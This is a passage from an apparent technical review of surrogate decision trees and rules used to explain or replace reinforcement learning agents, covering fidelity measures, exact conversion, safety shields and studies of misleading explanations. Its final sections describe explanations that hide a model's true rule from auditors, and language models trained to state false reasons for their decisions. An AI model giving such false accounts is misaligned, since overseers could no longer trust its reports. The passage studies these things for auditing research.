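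A good return is also weak evidence of which rule the network follows. On the pole-balancing task, Qian and colleagues found that linear rules from ReShap performed about as well as SILVER's. SILVER's rule for PPO gives the pole's angle and angular velocity equal weight, while ReShap's gives the angle about 6.5 times as much. The two rules may come from differently trained networks, which could explain the difference, but nobody could tell from the scores which rule described which network.

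### Which tree people read

A model can serve both uses only if people read the same model that plays. The trees in ReShap's diagrams have a depth of at most three, but the scores come from the full, unpruned trees. A reader who studies a diagram sees only the policy's first few splits and may infer a different action from the one the full tree would give.

The Atari trees are hard to understand even at this size. One path in the Ms Pacman tree checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and then chooses action 7. Qian and colleagues had a language model put this path into words, but its explanation still refers only to numbered features and thresholds. It doesn't mention ghosts or pellets, because nobody knows what the features stand for. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Their lander trees are much clearer. One path fires the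 main engine when the craft is falling fast enough and isn't rotating much in one direction.

Both Atari papers include a study with human readers, and the design is almost the same:

| | Qian and Zhao | ReShap |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 people trained in reinforcement learning | 50 people |
| Game and model | Ms Pacman, one decision tree | Ms Pacman, one decision tree |
| Task | Work out the tree's action in four states | Work out the tree's action in four states |
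| Measures | Time, correct answers, trust in the tree from 1 to 5 | Time, correct answers, trust in the tree from 1 to 5 |

The researchers credit the task to *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, which itself relies on computed measures because human studies are costly.

Qian and colleagues present the ReShap study's results only as charts of answers, times and ratings, and conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust. The charts can't support this conclusion for the network. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the tree would do, and the trust question was about the "decision-tree surrogate". Both papers also describe a task in which people watch clips of the network and the surrogate and rate each, but the trust measure defined in the papers covers only the tree. A participant could have answered all four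 questions correctly and rated the tree 5 without learning anything true about the network.

The participants may not have read ReShap's tree. The four questions in the paper give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. The Ms Pacman tree from October 2025 tests these same features, with thresholds of about 6,695, 2,305 and 14,173. ReShap's tree starts with features 13, 7 and 11 and has thresholds of about 20 or less. So the ratings appear to be for the older tree, which the researchers had fitted to 36 points, while the reported return and fidelity appear to be for a newer one.

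Both papers also say the tree was chosen for the study partly because it outperformed the PPO network. That is a reason to replace the network with the tree, but Bewley would count it against the tree as an explanation of the network.

### Converting a network exactly

If the tree gives the network's action in every possible state, fidelity and return can't conflict. NN2Rules produces this kind of exact match for classifiers. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) does so for agents, converting networks that choose among a fixed set of actions into soft decision trees, whose questions can combine several features.

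The conversion relies on the fact that, in many networks, each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. A unit is therefore "on" when it outputs the sum and "off" when it outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network is just weighted sums. The tree checks the units one by one to determine which are on.

Here is an invented network with two such units, where g is the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres and c is the closing speed in metres per second:

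- unit 1 = max(0, 2c − g)
- unit 2 = max(0, g − 30)
- score for braking = unit 1
- score for accelerating = unit 2 + 1

The network takes the action with the higher score. If unit 1 is off, braking scores 0 and accelerating scores at least 1, so the car accelerates whatever unit 2 does. If unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, the car brakes when 2c − g is more than 1. If both are on, it brakes when 2c − g is more than g − 29, which simplifies to c > g − 14.5. This gives an exact tree:

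```
2c > g?
├─ no  → accelerate
└─ yes → g > 30?
         ├─ no  → 2c − g > 1?
         │        ├─ yes → brake
         │        └─ no  → accelerate
         └─ yes → c > g − 14.5?
                  ├─ yes → brake
                  └─ no  → accelerate
```

The tree needs no training data and has no error to measure, and any fault found in it is also a fault in the network.

The difficulty is that the tree can become very large. Each extra unit can double the number of branches, so a network with 16 units could have 65,536 combinations of on and off. Many of these are impossible. For example, a unit that switches on at gaps over 50 metres can't be on while unit 2 is off. If the 16 units are in a single layer, at most 137 combinations can occur with two measurements, as in Mountain Car, and at most 2,517 with four, as in pole-balancing. The algorithm by Chang and colleagues removes redundant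 branches as it builds the tree.

Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the original network in Mountain Car, and up to twice as fast in pole-balancing. Unlike VIPER's proofs, a proof about this tree also applies to the network, because the two controllers are equivalent.

But exactness makes the tree hard to read. In the invented example, "2c > g" means that the car will close the gap in less than two seconds. A trained network is more likely to produce a test such as 0.31x − 1.87ẋ + 0.94θ + 0.22θ̇ > 0.06, and a tree may contain hundreds of such tests. A person can check each step with a calculator but won't see a strategy in the tree. Pruning the tree to a readable size would make it an approximation again. Exact conversion therefore produces a model that can be deployed and verified, but people can understand it only if the network is very small or unusually simple.

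### A program that takes over in an emergency

An engineer can also install both models. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, leave the network in control but add a simple program that takes over when the network's action would be unsafe. They look for a program that stays close to the network's actions, with a heavy penalty for reaching unsafe states. A proof tool then looks for a set of states with three properties:

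- It contains every state in which the system can start.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- If the program acts in any state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

At each step, a monitor predicts where the network's action would lead. If the predicted state is in the set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program acts. Either way, the system stays in the set and therefore remains safe.

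Suppose a car is approaching a wall and its emergency program brakes at 5 m/s². The safe set could be all states in which the car's stopping distance is no longer than the gap. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 40 metres. With 45 metres left, the network proposes holding the speed for another second. That would leave 25 metres, less than the 40 needed to stop, so the program brakes instead. One second later, the car is travelling at 15 m/s with 27.5 metres left and needs only 22.5 metres to stop.

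This arrangement avoids the usual drawback of replacement, because the network still chooses the actions in ordinary driving. The program can be simple because it only has to be safe. The guarantee depends on the model of the car's physics, though, and a wet road could make the model's braking figure wrong.

The deployed program imitates the network, but it isn't necessarily a good model for studying the network, because the proof doesn't require fidelity. The proof would still hold if somebody swapped the network for one that behaved quite differently, although the program might then have to step in more often. The program also misdescribes the network where an investigator would most want an accurate description. For example, it brakes in front of the wall when the network would have kept going. The monitor's log is more informative because it lists the states in which the network proposed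 something unsafe. An engineer could study those states with a separate surrogate that keeps the network's faults.

### Trees that forecast and act

*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to a single model for both uses. Its trees describe what an agent will do over the next several steps from a given starting state. Each node holds an action, and the branches below it represent the ways the situation could develop, with an estimated probability for each. For a car near a junction, such a tree might start with gentle braking, followed by holding speed if the other vehicle clears the junction (70%) or braking hard if it stops (30%).

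A tree that covers only what could follow from one state is easier to read than a tree for the whole policy. People can use it as a forecast while the network stays in control, or follow it as a plan. When a situation arises that the tree doesn't cover, somebody has to build a new one or hand control back to the network.

The "70%" forecast is about something different once the tree takes over. While the network drives, it is a prediction about the network in traffic, and it will be wrong if the network doesn't brake gently first. Once the tree drives, the car is certain to brake gently, so only the traffic can make the forecast wrong. This helps anyone who values predictability, but the benefit comes from replacing the network rather than explaining it better.

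### When one model is enough

One model can safely be used both to study a network and to replace it if it chooses the same action as the network in every state the network can reach. If it took control from the same starting states, it would stay within those states and earn the same return. Agreement in every recorded state isn't enough, because the recordings may not include some rare states. Converting the network exactly guarantees that the actions match, but people also have to be able to read the result.

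If the tree itself is the agent, a single model is enough, because nobody has to explain the network that trained it unless that network is still in use elsewhere.

An approximate tree can sometimes do both jobs well enough, but it has to pass a test of its fidelity in the states that matter for the question about the network, and a test of its return when it is in control. The engineer should run both tests on the tree that people actually read, at the size they read it. The results from Road Runner and the lunar lander show that passing one test is no evidence of passing the other.

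Even then, one tree may not serve both purposes for long. Suppose the tree shows that the network fails to brake for cyclists at dusk, and tests confirm it. Before installing the tree, the engineer has to add a rule that corrects the fault. The repaired tree drives better but no longer describes the network, so anyone still studying the network needs the old version.

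## Where and how closely the model must match the agent

A surrogate that chooses a different action from its agent in 1% of states may be an excellent description of the agent or a misleading one, depending on which states those are. Researchers can measure a classifier's fidelity on a fixed set of test examples, but an agent has no such set because its actions affect which states come up. Bewley therefore lists several ways to measure how well a surrogate matches an agent, and these measures can rank two surrogates in opposite orders.

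### Five measures of a match

Let m(s) be 1 if the surrogate and the agent choose the same action in state s, and 0 if they don't. Let d_B(s) be the share of time that the agent (B for black box) spends in state s when it is in control. Let d_W(s) be the share that the surrogate (W for white box) spends there when it is in control instead. Three kinds of fidelity differ only in how they weight the states:

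Fidelity on the agent's states: F_B = Σ d_B(s) × m(s)

Fidelity on the surrogate's states: F_W = Σ d_W(s) × m(s)

Fidelity on chosen states: F_C = Σ c(s) × m(s)

The investigator chooses the weights c(s), which add up to 1.

Two further measures compare what happens when each model is in control. V̄ is the average return a model collects, and ρ(s, a) is the share of time it spends in state s taking action a, known as its state-action occupancy:

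Return gap = |V̄_W − V̄_B|

Occupancy gap = H(½ρ_W + ½ρ_B) − ½H(ρ_W) − ½H(ρ_B)

The occupancy gap is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it runs from 0, for identical behaviour, to 1 bit, for behaviour with nothing in common.

| Measure | Question it answers | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| F_B | How often does the surrogate predict the agent's action in normal service? | Recordings of the agent |
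| F_W | If the surrogate were in control, how often would the agent have done the same? | Running the surrogate, and querying the agent in every state it reaches |
| F_C | Does the surrogate match the agent in the situations under investigation? | Querying the agent in those situations, or enough recordings of them |
| Return gap | Would putting the surrogate in control change the total reward? | Running both and recording their rewards |
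| Occupancy gap | Would the two reach the same states equally often and act alike there? | Running both and recording states and actions |

Bewley considers F_B the obvious default for explaining an agent. F_W matters for building a replacement, and DAgger and VIPER both train on the states the replacement reaches. F_W also matters for simulating long stretches of behaviour with a surrogate, because each simulated step starts where the surrogate's last action led.

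A return gap of zero shows very little about behaviour. The two programs that circle a ring road in opposite directions have the same return, but their occupancy gap is close to the maximum of 1 bit. An average can also hide differences between starting points. If a surrogate collects 10 more than the agent from half of its starting states and 10 less from the other half, the return gap is zero. Dahlin and colleagues avoid this by comparing the two returns at each of m starting states before averaging:

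Error = √( (1/m) Σ (V_B(s) − V_W(s))² )

For that surrogate, the error is 10. They then divide this error by the largest absolute return so that tasks with different rewards are comparable.

The occupancy gap is the most demanding of the five measures. Bewley points out that only one policy can produce a given occupancy, so a surrogate with a gap of zero would also score perfectly on every kind of fidelity and on return. But a perfect score shows nothing about states the policy never reaches, because their occupancy is zero whatever the policy would do there. If the agent never met a cyclist at dusk during the test, the occupancy gap can't show whether the surrogate would respond to one as the agent would. A tree small enough to read will rarely reach a gap of zero, and Bewley notes that narrowing the gap without closing it doesn't always improve fidelity or return.

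### Two surrogates for a driving agent

Suppose a driving agent spends 95% of its steps on open road, 4.5% at junctions and 0.5% facing an obstacle. It meets 30% of the obstacles at night, and it never brakes for those. An engineer who doesn't know about this fault has two surrogates to choose from. Surrogate A matches the agent everywhere except that it always brakes for obstacles. Surrogate B copies the failure at night but chooses the wrong action on 10% of the junction steps.

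| Situation | Share of the agent's steps | A matches | B matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Junction | 4.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Obstacle by day | 0.35% | 100% | 100% |
| Obstacle at night | 0.15% | 0% | 100% |
| All steps (F_B) | 100% | 99.85% | 99.55% |

Surrogate A has the higher fidelity on the agent's states. It would also collect the higher return, because it doesn't hit anything. But an engineer who reads A will wrongly conclude that the agent brakes for obstacles at night, while B shows that the agent doesn't.

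The return gap is no more reliable here. Suppose the penalty is 50 points for failing to brake for an obstacle and 5 for a wrong action at a junction. To keep the sums simple, this example treats each step separately and ignores covariate shift. In 1,000 steps, the agent then loses 75 points, A loses none and B loses 97.5. B is closer to the agent, with a gap of 22.5 against A's 75. If the penalty for a wrong action at a junction were 20 points instead, B would lose 165 and A would be closer. The ranking depends on the penalty for junction errors, which has nothing to do with whether a surrogate shows the fault at night.

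The occupancy gap is also smaller for A. If both surrogates visited each state as often as the agent, the gap in bits would equal the share of steps on which their actions differed from the agent's, which is 0.0015 for A and 0.0045 for B. Occupancy adds information only when the models' actions lead them into different states.

When fidelity is measured on chosen states, B can rank first however serious a junction error is. Over all the obstacle steps, A scores 70% and B scores 100%. The engineer doesn't have to suspect a problem at night to see this. If open road, junctions and obstacles get equal weight, A scores 90% and B about 97%.

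A high overall figure is also easy to reach. If the agent always holds its speed on open road, a tree with a single leaf marked "hold speed" has a fidelity of at least 95%. Anyone who reports 99% for a surrogate of this agent should also report the one-leaf tree's fidelity.

But equal weights can give most of the influence to states that hardly ever occur. Dahlin and colleagues tested their trees for Mountain Car on a grid of 100 positions by 100 speeds, counting each of the 10,000 combinations once. They used a similar grid for cart-pole. Every cart-pole run starts with the pole nearly upright and the cart near the middle, but the grid covers angles of up to 12 degrees and positions up to the edge of the track. Dahlin and colleagues warn that the network may rarely encounter many of these states, and suggest this as one reason their soft trees didn't perform in line with their grid scores.

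A grid still helps an engineer who wants to know how the agent would behave after a disturbance, but it is a poor guide to what the surrogate gets right in normal operation.

### Agreement over a whole run

The fidelity a surrogate needs also depends on how many steps it has to match. A surrogate with 99% fidelity chooses a different action from the agent in one decision out of a hundred, which may be acceptable for explaining single decisions. If these errors are independent, the chance that it matches the agent at every step of a 200-step run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a fidelity of about 99.95%.

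But errors are rarely independent. A tree that misjudges one kind of junction will be wrong for several steps in a row and then right for a long time. If its errors always came in bursts of 20, a 1% error rate would mean about one burst in every ten runs, and the tree would match about 90% of runs from start to finish. A surrogate that errs once or twice in most runs can therefore have the same fidelity as one that is perfect in nine runs and badly wrong in the tenth. To distinguish them, the engineer can report the share of whole runs that match as well as the share of steps.

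The calculation assumes that the agent stays in control and the surrogate only predicts its actions. If the surrogate takes over, covariate shift can make its error rate higher than F_B suggests.

### When several actions are equally good

Counting matches becomes misleading if the agent has no settled preference between two actions. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that must walk to the top right corner of a 20-by-20 grid. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for stepping into one of the muddy cells near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good.

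Suppose the agent picks between the two moves with equal probability. A surrogate that always goes up in those cells will match it only half the time, although it reaches the corner just as quickly. Even an exact copy of the agent would do no better, because it also picks at random (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5). No surrogate can score above 50% in these cells, and a reader who doesn't know this will think the surrogate is bad.

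Coppens and colleagues use the network's action probabilities to assign each state a set of acceptable actions. If the network gives "up" and "right" nearly equal probabilities, both count as correct. Their program then looks for rules that cover many states and are right more often than average. It needs fewer rules this way because it can choose whichever acceptable action makes a rule simpler.

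Counting any equally good action as a match is clearly an improvement if the surrogate will replace the agent, but if it is meant to describe the agent, that depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent always goes right when going up is equally good, a surrogate that always goes up scores 100% by this count and still mispredicts the agent's route. If the agent varies between the two, the surrogate should report both actions and how often the agent takes each, since a rule that gives only "go up" implies that the agent never goes right. An investigator can measure how well the surrogate captures this variation by comparing its action probabilities with the agent's in each state, instead of comparing single choices.

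Coppens and colleagues also note that one wrong action may greatly affect performance in one state and barely affect it in another. They therefore test their rules in the environment and refine them until they perform well. They say they do this to make sure the rules explain a sensible policy instead of an oversimplified one. This works if the network is sensible. If the network fails to brake for obstacles at night, refining the rules for performance would favour surrogate A.

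### Experiments on Mario, traffic and car following

Bewley argues that researchers often fit a model for one of these measures and then test it on another, citing several published experiments. Those experiments support the general complaint, but some are weaker evidence than Bewley suggests.

Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) fitted soft decision trees to a network that plays a Mario video game. Each question in a soft tree weighs many inputs at once and gives a probability of taking each branch. The researchers wanted to interpret the network by inspecting which inputs the questions weigh. According to Bewley, the trees were trained to match the network's actions in the states the network itself reached, but they were tested on how much reward they collected when they played. Their reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and increasing the depth from six to seven, which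 doubles the size of the tree, didn't improve it.

Bewley reports the trees' size and reward but not their fidelity, so this doesn't clearly illustrate, as Bewley claims, that fidelity and return are different goals. It would if the larger tree had matched the network more closely without playing better, but the larger tree may not have been any more faithful. A tree could lose 30% of the reward because it disagrees with the network in many states, because it disagrees in a few important ones, or because it drifts into states that the network never reaches. Finding out whether the tree describes the network therefore requires F_B, which can't be determined from the reward.

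Bewley's second example is the team's own traffic experiment. Medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, even though the largest were more than 99.9% accurate. That figure can apply only to the policy that was itself a decision tree, because accuracy for the other policy never exceeded about 97.5%.

The difference in crashes also rests on small numbers. Bewley and colleagues ran each tree 100 times for up to 1,000 steps and counted collisions and "stalls", in which traffic stopped, as failures. Except for the most heavily pruned trees, the first policy averaged one or two failures and the second three or four. Halving the failures can therefore mean just one fewer in 100 runs, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggested, but were not sure, that trees with fewer leaves drive more smoothly because they change speed less often. They also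 reported that failures broadly followed accuracy, which Bewley's later discussion leaves out.

The traffic results show that few mismatches matter. With 11 vehicles on the track, 100 full runs involve 1.1 million decisions. If a tree drove all the vehicles and was wrong in 0.1% of decisions, it would make about 1,100 errors. Only one or two of the runs would end in failure, so almost all of these errors must be harmless. A surrogate could make half as many errors as another and still be worse on the few decisions that cause collisions.

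The third example concerns a car that follows another at a safe distance. Bewley criticises a 2019 paper by Nageshrao and colleagues for comparing a network with its surrogate by how similar their actions look at each moment. *Interpreting Data of Reinforcement Learning Agent Controller* (Nageshrao, Jales Costa and Filev, 2020), a patent application for the carmaker Ford, appears to describe the same system. A neural network learns to set the car's acceleration from three inputs: the distance to the vehicle ahead, the difference in speed, and the car's own previous acceleration. A second program fits eight if-then rules to the network's outputs. Each rule has a central point and a linear formula. The final acceleration is an average of the eight formulas, with more weight for the rules whose central points are closest to the current state.

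Plotting two controllers' accelerations against time can suggest a difference in their rules where there is none, or hide a real one. If two cars follow identical rules but one starts half a second later, their accelerations differ at almost every moment of a changing journey, even though the cars would do the same thing in every state. If one car brakes early and the other late, but the vehicle ahead holds a steady speed, both cars settle at the same distance and their curves overlap until that vehicle slows down. It is better to take states from the network's journeys, feed each one to the rules, and record how far apart the two accelerations are. An average difference in metres per second squared is more useful than a share of exact matches, because two continuous outputs almost never agree exactly.

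Because the third input is the previous acceleration, testing the rules on the network's journeys is not enough to show that they could replace it. The designers penalised the network for sudden changes in acceleration, so its last acceleration is a good guide to its next one. In all eight rules, a higher previous acceleration leads to a higher new one. In a test on recorded journeys, the rules receive the network's actual previous acceleration. If the rules drive the car, they receive their own previous output, so an error at one step becomes an input at the next. F_B could therefore be high even if F_W is much lower.

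Bewley's complaint about unclear purposes fits the patent application well. Nageshrao and colleagues present the rules as a way for engineers to understand and troubleshoot the network, but the application also allows either the network or the rules to control the vehicle. Journeys driven by the network are the right test of whether the rules explain it, but engineers would need to let the rules drive to test them as a controller.

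### Explanations that fail in StarCraft II

Decision trees extracted to explain an agent can disagree with it more often than they agree. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, studied trained agents that control small armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. They count an explanation as successful if the extracted policy chooses the action the agent took. In a battle of two weaker units against one strong one, VIPER's trees succeeded only about 40% of the time, so about 60% of the explanations were for actions the agent didn't take.

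Liu, Chen and Tan blame the training objective. VIPER concentrates on states where a wrong action could cost a lot of reward, and nothing in its formula rewards agreement for its own sake. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

Adjusted return = U − η × (π(a|s) − π̃(a|s))²

U is the discounted return, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and π̃(a|s) is the tree's probability of doing so. The coefficient η sets the weight on fidelity. If η is 10 and the agent takes an action with probability 0.9 but the tree takes it with probability 0.2, the penalty is 4.9. The program lets a mixture of agent and tree play, fits a new tree to the results, and keeps the new tree if its adjusted return is higher than the old tree's. It stores at most ten candidates and drops the weakest.

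The researchers compared FIPE with DAgger and VIPER, and also tried FIPE with two other kinds of model. A nearest-neighbour model copies the agent's action from the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine weighs comparisons with selected recorded examples. They report "consistency", the share of actions that match the agent's. The two battles have three and eight soldiers on each side, respectively.

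| Method | Consistency, 3 soldiers | Win rate, 3 soldiers | Consistency, 8 soldiers | Win rate, 8 soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbour | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

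In the small battle, FIPE's tree matches the agent far more often than the other trees do. In the large one, the improvement is less than three percentage points, and the tree still fails to match about a fifth of the agent's actions. All five models in the large battle have a consistency between 76.5% and 79.1%, but their win rates range from almost zero to nearly 80%. The most consistent model wins less than a quarter of its battles. Consistency scores therefore don't show which models fight like the agent, so the models' errors must differ in kind or in where they occur.

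The two models that win most often in the large battle are also the hardest to read. Liu, Chen and Tan class them as interpretable, but a nearest-neighbour model explains an action with similar recorded battles, each with a long list of positions and health points, rather than with a rule.

FIPE's remedy also leaves part of the problem in place, because its objective still includes the return. In the driving example, surrogate A avoids a loss of 50 points each time it brakes for an obstacle at night. Its penalty for disagreeing with the agent there is η, so unless η is above 50, the adjusted return favours the surrogate that conceals the fault. For their overall comparison, Liu, Chen and Tan average consistency with normalised reward, and A would beat B on that score too. If the purpose is to explain the agent, the return should not be in the formula. They acknowledge that their models can't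 entirely replace the original agents, but a model used only for explanation doesn't need to.

The definition of consistency also leaves unclear which states were used. The formula seems to refer to the states that the agent visits, but the description says that the researchers measured consistency during 20 rounds of interaction and doesn't say which model was in control. If the extracted models were playing, the scores are F_W, and each model was tested on different states, because a model that lost quickly would have faced different decisions from one that survived to the end.

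### What a fidelity report should state

A reader can't interpret "99% fidelity" without knowing which states the researchers used. They should say whether the agent or the surrogate was in control, which tracks and traffic conditions they used, whether it was day or night, and whether they changed the mix of examples. Bewley and colleagues and Dahlin and colleagues both evened out the number of examples per action before fitting their trees, which stops a tree from ignoring rare actions. Doing the same to the test data changes the score. Suppose an agent holds its speed 90% of the time and brakes 10%, and a tree predicts every hold but only 80% of the braking. Its fidelity is 98% on the road and 90% on a balanced test set.

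The test states should come from different runs than the training states. In another of their experiments, Dahlin and colleagues fitted trees to a network that drives around racetracks, starting from the same point each time. They split the recorded images at random, so a test image could come from a moment before or after a training image in the same lap. The deeper trees reached near-perfect accuracy and drove these tracks as well as the network. But the accuracy score doesn't measure how well they would predict the network on a new track.

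The report should then show where the errors fall, by situation and by action. Braking when the agent doesn't is a different error from braking more gently than the agent does, but a single percentage doesn't distinguish them. If the network's estimates of return are available, the researchers can also estimate how much each kind of error would reduce the return. It also helps to give the number of recorded states each leaf is based on, because a rule based on 12 examples deserves less confidence than one based on 12,000.

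Uncertainty is greatest for rare situations. A random sample of 1,000 of the driving agent's steps has about a 22% chance of including no obstacles at night, in which case surrogate A would appear perfect. Even if a surrogate matches the agent at 50 out of 50 night obstacles, its true error rate there could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Successive steps in one run are so similar that they provide less evidence than the same number of separate encounters, so researchers should report the number of runs as well as the number of steps. They should also fit the surrogate several times, as Liu, Chen and Tan did, and report how much the score varies. If the agent chooses randomly between good actions, readers also need to know the highest score any surrogate could reach.

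For surrogate A, a report of this kind might read as follows:

- **States:** 200 separate runs of 200 steps with the agent in control, by day and by night, none of them used for fitting. A one-leaf tree scores 95%.
- **Errors:** fidelity is 99.85% overall, 100% on open road and at junctions, and 70% at obstacles. All 60 mismatches are at night, and in each one the surrogate brakes and the agent doesn't.
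- **Uncertainty:** the test included 60 obstacles at night and the surrogate was wrong at all of them, so it is very probably wrong at more than 95% of such obstacles.

An engineer who sees only the 99.85% figure will trust surrogate A and miss the fault, but one who also has the list of errors can use the same surrogate to find it directly.

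## Whether matching an agent's actions shows why it acts

A surrogate can match an agent's actions at every obstacle and still be wrong about what makes the agent brake. It may use a different feature of the state than the agent does, and comparing their actions won't reveal this as long as the two features change together.

### Two inputs that always change together

Suppose a driving agent has a radar that detects whether the vehicle ahead is slowing down and a camera that detects whether its brake lights are on. The agent brakes when the lights are on and ignores the radar. In the recordings, every vehicle that slows down also shows its brake lights. An engineer fits a tree whose only question is whether the vehicle ahead is slowing down.

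| Vehicle ahead slowing? | Brake lights on? | In the recordings | Agent | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Often | Brakes | Brakes |
| No | No | Often | Holds speed | Holds speed |
| Yes | No | Never | Holds speed | Brakes |
| No | Yes | Never | Brakes | Holds speed |

The tree's fidelity on the recordings is 100% because they don't include the situations in the last two rows. The engineer concludes that the agent will brake behind a slowing vehicle with broken lights, but it won't. The fitting algorithm can't prevent this mistake, because both questions separate the recorded actions perfectly, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

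Changing only one input reveals the difference. The engineer takes a recorded state in which the vehicle ahead is slowing and switches off its brake lights, leaving the radar reading unchanged. The tree still outputs "brake", but the agent holds its speed.

This test requires an agent that the engineer can query. An engineer who has only recordings needs them to include steps where the lights and the radar disagree. If that happens in 0.5% of the recorded steps, the tree's fidelity is still 99.5%, but a list of its mismatches would show that it errs exactly when the two disagree.

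*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls this kind of error "causal misidentification" and reports signs of it in natural imitation learning settings. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a well-known example in which a light on a car's dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that a hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light.

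Such an imitator can have very high fidelity. Suppose the driver brakes five times in 1,000 steps, for 20 steps each time, and the light lags one step behind the brake. The imitator then starts and stops braking one step late each time, which makes ten errors in total and a fidelity of 99%. But if the imitator drove the car, it would never start braking, because the light comes on only after the brake is applied.

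Trained agents can also rely on an unexpected input. In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so their positions are correlated. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents that thoroughly beat this opponent but can't return the ball once the opponent is hidden. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent was aiming past its opponent. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found the same flaw in an agent that received the positions as numbers. A tree that used only the positions of the ball and the agent's own paddle might predict such an agent well in ordinary games, but it would give readers no reason to suspect that the opponent mattered.

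### A perfectly faithful explanation can mislead

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) proved a theorem about this problem. They call an explanation misleading if it leads people to trust a black box they would not trust if they knew how it worked, or to distrust one they would trust. For the proof, they assume that people judge a model by which features it uses, and that people want it to use some, such as a defendant's criminal record, and not others, such as race.

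The theorem states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. The proof needs only two features:

- x₁ is a feature people want the model to use, and x₂ is one they prohibit.
- In the data, x₂ always equals x₁.
- The black box outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 if x₁ ≥ 0.

The explanation's output always matches the black box's on the data, so its fidelity is 100%. But the black box uses the prohibited feature, and the explanation includes only the acceptable one.

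Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. A potentially misleading explanation of an untrustworthy black box exists whenever

L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

L is the share of cases in which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the black box. ε_R is the disagreement between the black box and the best model that avoids the prohibited features. ε_A is the fidelity lost when the explanation of that model must also avoid them. ε₊ is the most disagreement a user will accept. If L and ε_R are 1% and ε_A is 0.5%, the total is 3.5%, so a user who is satisfied with 95% fidelity, and therefore accepts 5% disagreement, could receive a misleading explanation. ε_R will be small if a model can reconstruct race from other features, such as postcode.

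### What law students trusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions and showed them the 37 features in a set of court records on about 32,000 defendants. The students all agreed that a model should not use race or gender. They most wanted it to use past time in jail and past failures to appear in court.

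The researchers built a model that used race and gender, against the students' wishes, and ignored the two features they wanted. It predicted with 83% accuracy whether a released defendant would flee or commit another crime. The model was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it directly to some students. They also prepared three explanations of it.

Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random, and on that basis answered the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

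| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations have nearly the same fidelity, so fidelity can't account for the differences in trust. The students' written reasons show that they mostly looked for race and gender. They trusted the model when an explanation included neither, although the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

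Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% probably means one person in eleven. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is still too wide to be chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could be. Explanation 2 led nearly everyone to the same verdict as the model itself, even though it wrongly included two features that the model ignored. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that an explanation is correct either.

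None of these students could query the model. The remaining six could explore different explanations, such as by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The group is tiny, but the result makes sense because the students could ask about the features that worried them. An auditor with access to the model could go further by submitting each defendant's record twice, changing only the race.

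### Hidden rules in 720 language models

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested how well an auditor can work out a model's rule from its decisions, its stated reasons or its internal workings. They trained the rules into the models themselves, so they knew the right answers. The experiment had four stages:

1. They generated random decision trees for three tasks: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each case has ten fields, such as price and colour, and a tree of depth one to four uses one to four of them.
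2. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of each tree's decisions. They kept only models that were right in more than 95% of test cases.
3. They trained a third of the models to give only a decision, a third to add the true reason, and a third to add a false reason that named only irrelevant fields.
4. An auditor received ten random cases with the model's decisions, and usually one further kind of evidence. The auditor was the language model GPT-5.1, which wrote down a rule. A second language model applied that rule to 90 other cases.

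There were 720 models, 20 for each combination of task, depth and type of reason. The score is how often the auditor's rule gives the same decision as the model. Zhong and colleagues call this accuracy, but it measures fidelity, with the auditor's rule as the surrogate.

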